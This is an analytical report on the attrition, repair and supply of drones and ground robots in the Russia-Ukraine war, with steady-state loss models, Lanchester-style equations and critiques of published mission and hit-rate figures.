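# Attrition, repair and supply as limits on fielding autonomous military systems

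## What keeps a military robot in service?

An uncrewed system is a military aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no person aboard, steered by software or by a human at a distance. Armies have owned them for decades, mostly in small numbers, for jobs such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 greatly increased their use. Ukraine's forces now use thousands of them every day, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army's research centre.

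Like a truck or a tank, a robot adds to an army's strength only while somebody keeps it working. Militaries call this sustainment, which covers everything that keeps equipment usable after delivery, including spares, repair, energy, software updates and trained people. Attrition is the loss of people or equipment over time from enemy action, accident or breakdown.

### Machines that come back and machines that do not

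How much sustainment a machine needs depends first on whether it is meant to return. An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, usually into a target. Long-range one-way drones, which look like small aeroplanes, fly into depots and factories far behind the front. Both types are expendable, meaning built to be used once, so they need batteries, crews and current software for launch but no sustainment afterwards.

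Other aircraft fly home to recharge and reload. Small quadcopters such as the Chinese-made Mavic watch the ground and sometimes drop grenades, and heavier multirotor bombers carry larger loads. One of Molloy's interviewees said that a Mavic flies 3 km as sold, and that his unit's antennas and signal boosters extend this to 15 km each way, with luck and no jamming. Ground robots (UGVs) haul supplies, fetch the wounded, lay mines and occasionally shoot. Uncrewed boats attack ships or carry cargo. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat put an armed ground robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

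Most of these returning machines are attritable, meaning they are reusable but cheap enough that their loss is acceptable. Soldiers near Kharkiv build a ground robot for about $5,500, according to Zakharchenko's *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* (2026). Another unit told Kyiv Post that its base model costs around $22,000. Large aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper belong in a different class. An MQ-9 costs tens of millions of dollars, a ground crew flies it by satellite link, and its owner expects it to keep returning for years.

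The labels describe how an army uses a machine as much as how a factory built it. A ground robot that carries water one day can carry explosives into a bunker the next. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about FPV airframes, which units turn into bombers, scouts or radio relays by swapping components.

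### The front in Ukraine

Ukrainian officers now describe the front as a contested zone rather than a line. Anything that moves in this zone is likely to be seen and attacked. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) puts its usual width at 15 km. A "middle battle area", from which artillery and drones strike into the zone, extends up to about 30 km further. Ukraine has used drones to impose a belt of heavy attack about 30 km deep along the front, and Russia has copied the method. Watling studied some of Ukraine's most successful units and withheld their planning numbers for security, so these distances are rules of thumb. Open ground, such as a river or an exposed road, often sets the actual boundary.

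The ground behind the front matters more for supply than the front-line trench does. Watling notes that a defender often finds it easier to hit whatever is bringing ammunition forward than to hit the troops who need it. Trucks stop well short of the front, and Bidochko cites documented cases of soldiers walking as far as 25 km to reach or leave a position. In the Kharkiv region, reporters from the German broadcaster DW found unharvested maize, deserted villages and burnt-out cars along the roads. They also found a basement command post a few kilometres back, where soldiers watched the area on screens.

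### One robot, from delivery to loss

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a ground robot, a Tarhan, on a winter supply run for Khartiia, a formation of Ukraine's National Guard. The Tarhan is a box on a chassis and carries nearly 200 kg.

Ukrainian units get ground robots from donors or from the state, in part through an online marketplace described in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. The robots rarely arrive fit for use, so units put parts and skilled technicians' time into them before they are deployed. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, an officer of the Azov Corps says units must modify "basically every one". The army normally steers ground robots at long range over Starlink, the satellite internet service, but the robots come without a Starlink terminal, and many lack night-vision or thermal cameras.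 The 93rd Brigade fits its own control board to every model it owns so that the electronics match. Khartiia's technicians solder in extra communication modules, program the systems and put each robot through test runs.

On the evening of the run, mechanics loaded the Tarhan onto a trailer behind a pickup. After an hour's drive they collected a supply sergeant with the call sign "Demon", whose men loaded the robot with ammunition, water, energy drinks and cigarettes. At the launch site everyone hurried, because a Russian drone could strike at any moment. Demon telephoned the operator, who was watching a camera feed dozens of kilometres away. A minute later the robot rolled off the trailer and travelled alone in the dark, over snow and ice at about 8 km/h, to the soldiers who unloaded it.

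Evacuating one casualty by robot usually involves half a dozen or more parts of the 3rd Assault Brigade, a medic told Kyiv Post. A flying drone checks the route first, attack drones often cover it, and sometimes a second robot carrying jammers drives alongside the first.

Battery life limits how often a robot can be used. The batteries in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade's robots should last 20 km according to the manual, but they drain much faster in deep mud and snow. An operator quoted in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* said his crew sometimes makes it one way and then waits six to eight hours for charging. Armies measure the effect as availability, the share of a fleet that is fit for use at a given moment. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said his unit's Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. That is nearly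 five hours a trip and about 12 percent of the month. The soldier did not say how the other 88 percent was divided between charging, repair and waiting for a task.

A robot can lose its link to the operator at any point on its route. Many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, Bidochko writes, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the contested zone. Units switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and flying relays, each of which has its own weakness. A soldier told CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that trees and jamming both make Starlink unreliable because the terminal needs GPS to locate itself.

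Mines, FPV drones, flat batteries, craters and lost video signals can all stop a military robot. Someone then has to decide whether it is worth recovering. Soldiers of the 33rd Brigade walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to free a bogged robot, which puts people back on the ground the robot was supposed to keep them off. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian troops show evacuation of damaged ground robots from outskirts of Pokrovsk* reports the same practice in the 25th Airborne Brigade. That brigade described its robots to UNITED24 Media as "expensive assets" that "often become expendable", which fairly describes attritable equipment in practice.

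A robot recovered after a hit has a decent chance of being repaired. A Khartiia soldier told Zakharchenko that about 90 percent of the components survive a hit that stops the robot, and that his workshop sometimes returns one to service the same day. Jorge Rivero writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Ukrainian brigades keep ten to twelve people in such workshops to diagnose faults, make replacement parts, and change radio frequencies and software. Some robots last for dozens of runs this way, but others last for only one.

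The permanent loss rate, which is the chance that a machine sent on one mission never returns to service, ultimately matters most. An undamaged robot in a ditch that nobody can reach counts as a permanent loss, while a robot that an FPV drone hits and mechanics repair by morning does not.

### Who is steering

An autonomous system, in the broad sense, is an uncrewed system that carries out some function without a human directing it at that moment. The function can be anything from holding a course to choosing whom to attack, and using one word for both causes much confusion.

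Remote control is still the norm, with a person watching the video and working the controls. Jamming has so far led to more changes in the control link than in the pilot's role. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones that trail a fibre-optic cable now make up 70 percent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These drones emit no radio signal to jam, so a human's commands can still get through.

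Automatic guidance in the last seconds of flight is the most common step beyond that. The pilot still chooses the target and locks onto it on the screen, and the drone keeps flying toward it after the connection drops. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. The technique spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

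Bidochko writes that most ground systems described as navigating autonomously follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and that operators still make the important decisions. Developers are working on driving without GPS and on getting a robot to continue or turn back after it loses contact. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with the National Guard called the present stage "task-level autonomy".

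Software that chooses targets without a person deciding what to strike has now probably killed people. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that on approach its software looked for a final target it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up short of the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

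Missing antennas and radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but they would also fit a drone on a preset course. The claim about target choice rests on code that Ukrainian specialists read from the onboard computer. Nvidia confirmed only that photographs showed its hardware.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is also testing such systems in occupied Crimea. A drone developer cited in Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that drones in a Ukrainian test selected and struck targets with no human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can operate with or without a pilot.

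Autonomous systems remain a small share of the war. Meduza notes that until this summer, both armies used machine vision at scale only after an operator had picked the target. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. No published count supports his estimate, but officials describe ground robots in much the same way. Ihor Shmyryov of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told UNITED24 Media that the operator controls the platform and makes the key decisions.

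### A task, a soldier, an army

Before the robots came, Demon drove supplies to the front himself. Now he rides as far as the launch site, supervises the loading and calls the operator, and a robot covers the most dangerous kilometres. When Ukrainian units say that robots replace people, they nearly always mean that a robot has taken over one task in someone's job.

It is harder to show that robots replace soldiers. A director at RoverTech, a robot maker, estimates that moving 500 kg to a position takes up to ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kg each, or one robot. Even if he is right, the number of soldiers the army saves depends on what those ten did between trips and on how many operators, drivers and mechanics the robot needs. Rivero, who operated bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan, expects machines to take over some missions and free infantry for others.

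To replace an army, machines would have to do everything a force does, including holding ground, supplying and repairing themselves, and deciding what to do next. Fedorov's aim is narrower. He wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Even Khartiia's attack of late 2024, which Bidochko calls Ukraine's first fully robotised operation, relied on people to prepare and repair the robots.

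### Where the figures come from

Most numbers about this war's robots come from someone with a stake in them: a government at war, a unit that wants equipment, or a company that sells it. People probably invent these numbers less often than they repeat them without their original conditions. In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff modelled the routine use of ground robots and estimated that it could cut casualties in the units using them by at most 30 percent. Bidochko reports this as a model's estimate, but Rivero and Euromaidan Press both present it as a reduction that robots have already achieved. Independent research also contains errors. Molloy describes a rise from about 5,000 drones a year to 4.5 million FPV drones as an increase of 900 percent, when it is 900-fold.

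Accounts of the 3rd Assault Brigade, which reporters visit often, give different figures. A colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute says robots carry 70 percent of the brigade's frontline supplies, while Rivero says 80 percent. The brigade's robot commander told Kyiv Post that they deliver ten tons in a typical week and up to 370 tons in a month, although ten tons a week is little more than 40 a month. Different dates and different meanings of "logistics" may explain some of these discrepancies, but none of the accounts gives enough detail to be sure.

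Most of the incentives favor reports that make the robots look successful. Ukrainian units earn points for verified missions and exchange them for equipment. Verification makes it hard to invent a mission, but units can still favor missions that earn points. Donors paid for about half of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots, so good publicity can bring the brigade money. An officer accompanied Kyiv Post's reporter at the brigade, and the unit checked the article for security leaks but changed nothing. The Ukrainian and Russian governments both have reason to understate their own losses and overstate the enemy's. Most of the accessible reporting comes from the Ukrainian side, so Russian practice is harder to judge.

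Successes are also publicized more than failures. Videos of robots bringing wounded men home are common, while the mistake of using the same supply route for half a year came to light because a commander described it to Euromaidan Press. Statements against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve extra weight, even when they are imprecise. A soldier discussing a celebrated robot rescue told CEPA that if his side ran a hundred missions like it, 95 would fail.

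## How do losses, repair and production set the size of a robot force?

Deliveries add robots to an army's fleet, and permanent losses remove them. An army that knows both rates can calculate how many missions a day it can sustain and how many robots it must own. The same arithmetic applies to any reusable uncrewed system, but ground robots are the best example because Ukraine publishes monthly counts of their missions.

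### From deliveries to missions

Let D be the number of new robots an army receives each day. Let h be the chance that a mission ends with the robot seriously damaged or lost, and let r be the share of those robots that crews recover, repair and return to service. The permanent loss rate, q, is the part of h that repair does not undo:

q = h(1 − r)

If 30 percent of missions end badly and mechanics save half of the robots involved, q is 15 percent.

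An army that runs M missions a day permanently loses qM robots a day. Its fleet stays the same size when those losses equal deliveries, a condition engineers call a steady state. Setting qM equal to D gives the number of missions the army can sustain:

M = D/q

At a permanent loss rate (q) of 15 percent per mission, three new robots a day support 20 missions a day. The average robot makes 1/q missions, or between six and seven, including the one on which it is lost. If every mission carries the same risk, 15 percent of robots are lost on their first, while about one in five is still working after ten. Ukrainian units describe some robots that last for dozens of runs and others that last for one, and luck would produce much of that difference even if the machines were equally good.

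The mission rate depends on the share of damaged robots that mechanics fail to save, so a small improvement in repair can have a large effect. Going from no repair to saving half of the damaged robots doubles the mission rate, and so does going from 80 to 90 percent. With h still at 30 percent, that second improvement would let the same three deliveries a day support 100 missions instead of 50. Halving h would also double the mission rate. An army can therefore compare a recovery team, a better jammer and a bigger factory order by how many missions per day each would add.

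### Availability and the size of the fleet

Let A be the fleet's availability. The US Department of Defense's *Sustainment Health Metrics in Support of Materiel Availability* (2024) makes it one of the main measures of how well the military maintains its equipment. In practice, maintainers calculate it from time:

A = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

A British defence standard quoted in *Availability Demonstration* counts both operating and standing by as uptime. Downtime covers planned maintenance, repairs, and any wait for parts, mechanics or transport. A robot that needs a two-hour repair but waits five days for a motor is down for those five days as well.

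Availability does not appear in the formula for sustainable missions, which seems odd, since a robot in a workshop cannot carry anything. But a robot in a workshop is also in little danger of disappearing on a supply run. If few robots are fit, the army runs fewer missions and loses fewer machines, and as long as deliveries continue the fleet grows until D/q missions a day are possible again. Low availability mainly raises the number of robots the army must own to get there. If each available robot runs m missions a day, the required stock is

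N = D/(A·m·q)

In the example above, where each available robot runs one mission a day, the army needs 40 robots at 50 percent availability, or 80 at 25 percent, to run 20 missions a day. It buys the extra 40 robots only once, whereas a high permanent loss rate means it needs replacements every day.

Low availability also makes the fleet take longer to reach its final size. The fleet changes by D − A·m·q·N each day and closes about two-thirds of the gap to that size in 1/(A·m·q) days, which is 13 days at 50 percent availability and 27 days at 25 percent. An army that needs the missions this week, or that has a fixed stock and no deliveries, does lose missions when availability falls.

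The availability of the Termit robot described in the previous section is unknown, but the stock formula uses only the product of A and m. The Termit made 18 trips in a month, so that product is 0.6 missions a day for each robot the unit owns.

### Ukraine's ground robots

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, or about 137 a day, according to Asia Times (2026). *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports 25,143 supply and evacuation missions for August, or about 811 a day. If 137 robots arrived every day and each one replaced a loss, the loss rate per mission, q, would be 137/811, or about 17 percent, and a robot would last about six missions.

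The true rate is probably lower. The 17 percent figure requires the whole target to arrive on schedule and none of it to enlarge the fleet, yet the fleet is almost certainly growing. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Robots that equip a new unit do not replace losses, so the calculation should leave them out:

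q = (D − daily growth of the fleet)/M

How much this matters depends on how many missions each robot runs. Missions rose from about 643 a day in July to 811 in August. If the average robot ran 0.6 missions a day, as the Termit did, the army needed about 280 extra robots to cover the increase, or nine a day, and q falls only to 16 percent. If the average robot ran one mission every ten days, the army needed nearly 1,700 extra, or 54 a day, and q falls to 10 percent. The ministry's mission counts do not include fleet size, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer.

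Deliveries may also be well short of 137 a day. In July, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) that units had received "thousands" of the robots it had ordered. In August, the ministry repeated the figure of 22,000 orders in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) but gave no total for deliveries. Spread over a full year, 22,000 robots would be 60 a day. But donations and the brigades' own purchases add robots that the ministry's contracts don't cover.

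The table shows how far the answer moves. Each row assumes that every delivery replaces a loss.

| Assumption | Robots delivered per day | Missions per day | Implied q | Missions per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full target, August missions | 137 | 811 | 17% | 5.9 |
| Full target, October missions | 137 | 1,013 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 22,000 robots over the year, August missions | 60 | 811 | 7% | 13.5 |
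| Full target, August missions plus 137 unrecorded failures | 137 | 948 | 14% | 6.9 |

The October figure comes from *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026), which reports 31,398 missions. Farrell also writes that units log each successful mission to earn points, so failures may be missing from the count. The last row therefore adds one unrecorded mission for every robot lost. Including failed missions from which the robot returned would lower q further.

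The August count also covers only supply and evacuation, so it leaves out robots that drive into a bunker and explode, even though these attacks use up delivered robots too. Bidochko reports that combat makes up only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. If that share held nationally, and if every combat robot were on a one-way trip, attacks would use up about 17 robots a day, an eighth of the target.

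The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, but even these rough figures show that such losses cannot be typical. The delivery target of 137 robots a day is 0.6 for each of 230 units. If every unit lost two a day, the total would be 460, more than three times the target. At five a day it would be 1,150, although the army recorded only about 811 missions a day in August. Fewer units had robots when he spoke, but the rate is also implausible for January's 117 units. Two losses a day in each would come to 234, and the army recorded only 242 missions a day that month. The brigade may well have lost that many, but it must have been fighting in an unusually dangerous place, using robots unusually heavily, or counting machines that it later repaired.

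### The repair queue

Repair saves robots, but it also keeps them out of use for a while, and an army has to own enough to cover the gap. On average,

robots in repair = arrivals per day × mean days per repair

If three damaged robots reach a workshop each day and each stays for four days, the workshop holds 12. *Models and Techniques for Recoverable Item Stockage* (Hillestad and Carrillo, 1980), a study for the US Air Force, gives the fuller version of this calculation, known as Palm's theorem. If arrivals are random and independent, with a constant average rate, and the workshop always has spare capacity, the number of robots in repair follows a Poisson distribution. That distribution depends on the mean repair time, so it is the same whether most repairs take about four days or a few take weeks, as long as the mean is the same. With an average of 12 in repair, the workshop would hold 16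 or more on about one day in six, and a unit with exactly 12 spare robots would often be short.

The condition about spare capacity is the most likely to fail at the front. If robots arrive faster than mechanics can repair them, the queue keeps growing. A workshop that receives four robots a day and repairs three has 30 more waiting after a month. Long queues form even before arrivals outpace repairs, because robots arrive in clusters and a nearly full workshop cannot catch up between them.

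A full workshop also changes the formula for missions. Suppose it can return at most c robots a day. The army now has c repaired robots and D new ones to set against hM seriously damaged or lost ones, so

M = (D + c)/h

In the earlier example, three deliveries a day and a workshop that saved half the damaged robots supported 20 missions. This required the workshop to return three robots a day. If it can repair only two a day, the army can sustain about 17 missions, and a repairable robot joins the backlog every other day. One more repair a day would then support as many extra missions as one more delivery.

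Mechanics can shorten the queue by taking parts from one broken machine to fix another, a practice the Air Force calls cannibalization. A robot waiting for a motor can supply a camera to a second robot and a control board to a third. Hillestad and Carrillo point out that models that omit cannibalization overstate how many spares a force needs.

The Air Force had a more basic worry about Palm's theorem, which was that failure and repair rates change during a war. Planners had been using peacetime formulas with higher failure rates. Hillestad and Carrillo describe a squadron whose failures might jump when fighting starts, then fall as the enemy destroys its aircraft. Its repair capacity might start near zero because the specialists and test equipment have not arrived, build up, and then collapse after an attack on the airbase. The steady-state average may not describe any of those days. They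 instead calculate the expected number of items in repair by adding up all past arrivals, each multiplied by the chance that it is still in repair. Crawford (1981) also develops this method in *Palm's Theorem for Nonstationary Processes*.

One of their examples applies easily to robots. Some aircraft engines have to be repaired at a distant depot, and no transport can take them there in the first days of the war. Until it can, every engine that needs the depot adds to the backlog, however good the depot is. A brigade has the same problem with its broken robots when the route to the rear workshop is under attack.

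*Metric* (Sherbrooke, 1968), an influential model of Air Force spares, used r differently, for the chance that a base could repair a failed part itself. All other failed parts went to a depot and could still come back. A ground robot may be lost because nobody can reach it. A brigade that reports repairing 90 percent of the robots in its workshop may still have a low r, because that figure excludes the robots it left in the field.

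### Putting the enemy into the equations

So far the enemy has been a fixed risk on each mission. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations in which two forces destroy each other, and military analysts still use them. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel’s Verification of Lanchester’s Square Law*, sets out two versions. The "square law" describes aimed fire, in which each side's losses depend on the number of enemies shooting:

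dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bx

Here x and y are the sizes of the two forces, dx/dt is the daily change in x, and a is the number of x that each y destroys in a day. The "linear law" describes duels, or fire into an area, where losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters, so dx/dt = −axy.

The steady-state model is a form of the linear law with deliveries added. Suppose every enemy drone on patrol raises the risk of each mission by a small amount k, so that q = ky. Then

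dN/dt = D − ky·A·m·N

If the enemy doubles its drones, q doubles and the army can sustain half as many missions. This should be roughly right while drones have trouble finding robots. When there are more robots than the drones can attack, losses depend mostly on the number of drones, as in the square law, and each extra robot lowers the risk to the others. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) covers both cases by multiplying the number of shooters by 1 − (1 − P)^x, where P is the chance that any one of x targets is available to hit. This factor is close to Px when targets are few and hard to find, which gives the linear law, and approaches 1 when there are many targets, which gives the square law.

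The difference becomes important when both sides receive replacements. Add constant deliveries to the square law:

dx/dt = D₁ − ay and dy/dt = D₂ − bx

Suppose each side receives 100 machines a day, and each machine destroys 0.05 enemy machines a day. The sides balance at 2,000 machines each, but the balance is unstable. A side that gets 100 machines ahead destroys more and loses fewer, and its lead doubles about every two weeks. In the steady-state model, by contrast, a fleet that shrinks runs fewer missions, loses fewer robots and recovers.

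Real supply is rarely constant, and this can restore stability. The lecture notes *War Duration* describe a 1999 model by Bellany in which each side has a maximum force, K, and each day replaces a fixed fraction, ρ, of its missing force. The deliveries term becomes ρ(K − x), so a side that has lost more receives more. A lasting stalemate follows if the product of the two replacement rates exceeds the product of the two destruction rates, and if each side's maximum resupply exceeds the losses the enemy would inflict at full strength. Bellany thought the major wars of the twentieth century met these conditions, and suggested that the Falklands War of 1982 was short because neither side could resupply easily.

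Bellany also argued that a stable front frees effort for attacks on the enemy's sources of supply, which can break the stalemate. For robots, those sources would be factories, depots and workshops. The equations allow this, since lowering an enemy's ρ or K can remove the stable balance. Whether wars are won that way is a historical question, and *War Duration* expresses mild doubt that other readers would draw the same conclusions from the equations.

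### Where the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the loss rate is constant, but the evidence for it is weak even in well-documented battles. Stymfal re-examined the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, for which American daily casualty records survive. The square law, with two waves of American reinforcements added, reproduces the number of US troops in action almost perfectly. But when Stymfal calculated the American loss coefficient separately for each day, using estimated Japanese strength, it varied widely and tended to fall over time. Many other versions of the equations fitted nearly as well. A smooth curve of total strength can therefore hide large daily changes in the loss rate.

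Ground robots do jobs with very different risks. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, for whom Ukrainian units lost six robots before a seventh brought him back. At a loss rate of 17 percent, six losses in a row would happen about once in 43,000 attempts, so that route was surely far more dangerous than the average one. A fleet's q is an average over all its missions, so the rate for a fleet that mostly carries water and ammunition is a poor guide to losses in a fleet that fights. Suppose supply runs lose 10 percent of robots and assaults lose 80 percent. If 5 percent of missions are assaults, q is 13.5 percent and 137 new robots a day support about 1,000 daily missions. If 20 percent are assaults, q rises to 24 percent and the same number of new robots supports about 570.

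Losses also come in bunches. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports an assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. That is reasonable at the national level, where 28 robots would be about five hours of deliveries at the target rate. But the unit that sent them would wait about 47 days for 28 more if it received an average share. The steady-state formula holds for a brigade only if someone moves robots to it from elsewhere.

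The formula also assumes that there is an operator for every mission. Availability figures do not show whether this is true, because Department of Defense rules exclude a unit's personnel strength and training from them. A fleet with no trained operators could still report 90 percent availability. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. If missions take five hours, as the Termit's did, 811 missions a day would fill about 500 eight-hour shifts at the controls. Where operators are the limit, delivering more robots adds to the number in storage without increasing the number of missions.

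The enemy can also change q. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu objects to Lanchester's fixed coefficients because a drone's value in Ukraine changes with its operator's skill, its software, the jamming around it and the latest countermeasures. A single Russian change can affect both h and r. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used new equipment to jam the satellite frequencies on which many robots depend. A robot that loses its link is more likely to be disabled, and it may stop where nobody can recover it. If h rises from 30 to 40 percent while r falls from 50 to 25 percent, q doubles from 15 to 30 percent and the number of missions the force can sustain falls by half.

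The fleet needs time to settle after such a change. At a loss rate of 17 percent per mission, closing two-thirds of the gap to the new steady size takes about ten days if each robot runs 0.6 missions a day, and about two months if it runs one every ten days. If Russia changes its methods faster than that, the fleet never reaches a steady state, and D/q is only the level it is moving toward.

Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026). The model predicts this when losses outrun deliveries, because someone still has to carry the ammunition. But 4,000 hits in under 11 months is only about 12 a day, and some of those robots may have returned to service. Ukraine's General Staff counts only 3,213 in a separate tally that goes back to 2022.

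## How quickly are drones and ground robots lost?

No army publishes a permanent loss rate for its drones or ground robots. Soldiers, manufacturers and analysts instead publish hit rates, interception rates, monthly totals of drones used, and lists of photographed wrecks. News reports often treat all of these as losses, although they measure different things. An FPV drone that destroys a truck is lost in a successful attack. If it crashes into a tree instead, it is also lost, and the crew needs another drone to attack the same truck. A ground robot that turns back at a flooded crater has failed its mission, but its unit can use it again.

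The permanent loss rate is the useful measure for machines meant to return, but for expendable drones it is the share that hit something, because that share determines how many an army must buy for each target.

### FPV drones

Most FPV drones miss their targets. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a 2025 study by Watling and Reynolds for the British think tank RUSI, found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the skill of the crew. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, then the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, put the success rate at 20 to 40 percent for both sides. He counted a success only if the drone hit its target and somebody recorded the impact, so unrecorded hits count as failures. The two estimates agree so closely that they may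 rest partly on the same units' records.

The most detailed breakdown comes from a single Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports statistics that Jajcay kept while volunteering with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting his other figures.

| Result of the sortie | Share |
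|---|---|
| Drone hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | about 3% |
| Everything else, including crashes and flat batteries | about 10% |

A little over half of these drones reached their targets, which is above the range Watling and Reynolds give. But Jajcay counted only drones that took off. Including the requests his team turned down because of bad weather, technical faults or jamming lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground unless the crew could fix it. Without repairs, 100 delivered drones meant roughly 75 launches and 32 explosions on target.

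Much of the trouble came from the radio link. The pilot could be 10 km away, so when the drone dropped toward its target, trees, buildings or a hill could cut off the video. Pilots sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let momentum carry it there, which made it hard to hit anything as small as a doorway. The drones used unencrypted analogue signals, and in busy sectors a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies. Flying two drones on the same channel usually caused a crash. Ukrainian infantry also carried small jammers and switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

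Some losses to Russian jamming were avoidable. Jajcay says commanders occasionally insisted on a flight when jammers were almost certainly operating near the target. Brovdi complained that the state kept buying drone models that no longer worked well, and that pilots kept receiving them, "but the list of hit targets does not grow".

These figures are partly out of date, because most of the National Guard's drones now use fibre-optic cable. A cable prevents jamming and frequency clashes, which ended about 37 percent of Jajcay's sorties. If those sorties had succeeded as often as the rest, the overall success rate would have been 68 percent instead of 43. The real gain is probably smaller, because the cable can snag on obstacles and easily tangles when the drone circles a target or doubles back.

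National totals give a rough check on Brovdi's range. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* quotes defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that FPVs and bombers made 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's consumption that year at more than 200,000 drones a month, or at least 2.4 million. The Institute for the Study of War puts FPV production at about three million. Dividing the strikes by these totals gives 34 and 27 percent, both within Brovdi's range. The true FPV rate should be lower, because the strike count includes bombers, which can return and strike again.

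### Ukraine's drone use in January 2026

The best figures for 2026 are monthly totals from Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military. They count drones used but don't include a hit rate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones flew three sorties per minute in January* (2026) reports 140,677 combat sorties that month. His forces expended 37,054 FPVs, 1,119 night bombers, 936 Mavics and 2,272 interceptors, which are drones that attack other drones (1,301 fixed-wing and 971 copters). That is 41,381 aircraft, or 29 for every 100 sorties, and nine in ten were FPVs.

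The FPVs' hit rate cannot be worked out from these numbers, because the report does not separate their hits from those of bombers. The forces reported hitting 896 targets a day, or nearly 28,000 in the month. Dividing that total by the number of FPVs gives 75 percent, far above any other estimate, but bombers hit many of those targets, and a single bomber can attack night after night. The FPV hit rate could therefore be almost anything below 75 percent.

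The figures are more useful for estimating losses of reusable drones. If each FPV and each interceptor flew once, other aircraft flew the remaining 101,000 or so sorties. The forces lost 2,055 bombers and Mavics, or 2 percent per sortie. The actual rate for these two types is probably higher, because reconnaissance planes must have flown some of those sorties and Brovdi's list gives no losses for them. If reconnaissance planes flew half, the loss rate for bombers and Mavics was 4 percent. January's fog and blizzards may also have made the month unusual.

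Drones also cause some of Russia's drone losses. Brovdi's forces reported destroying 2,128 Russian reconnaissance and strike drones in January. Military Times' *Ukraine blinds Russian target seekers with drone-on-drone combat* reported almost 650 visually confirmed cases since May 2024 in which ordinary Ukrainian FPVs intercepted Russian reconnaissance planes. Unlike FPVs, these planes are meant to return, so Russia also loses the later flights each one would have made.

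### Long-range drones

Long-range one-way drones spend hours flying over an enemy country full of radars, missiles and guns. RUSI researchers interviewed Ukrainian officers and found that about 10 of the 100 to 150 drones sent at a well-protected Russian target reach it. According to the study, as quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025), the small warheads often do negligible damage, which repair crews can quickly undo. At $20,000 to $80,000 a drone, getting one to the target costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million.

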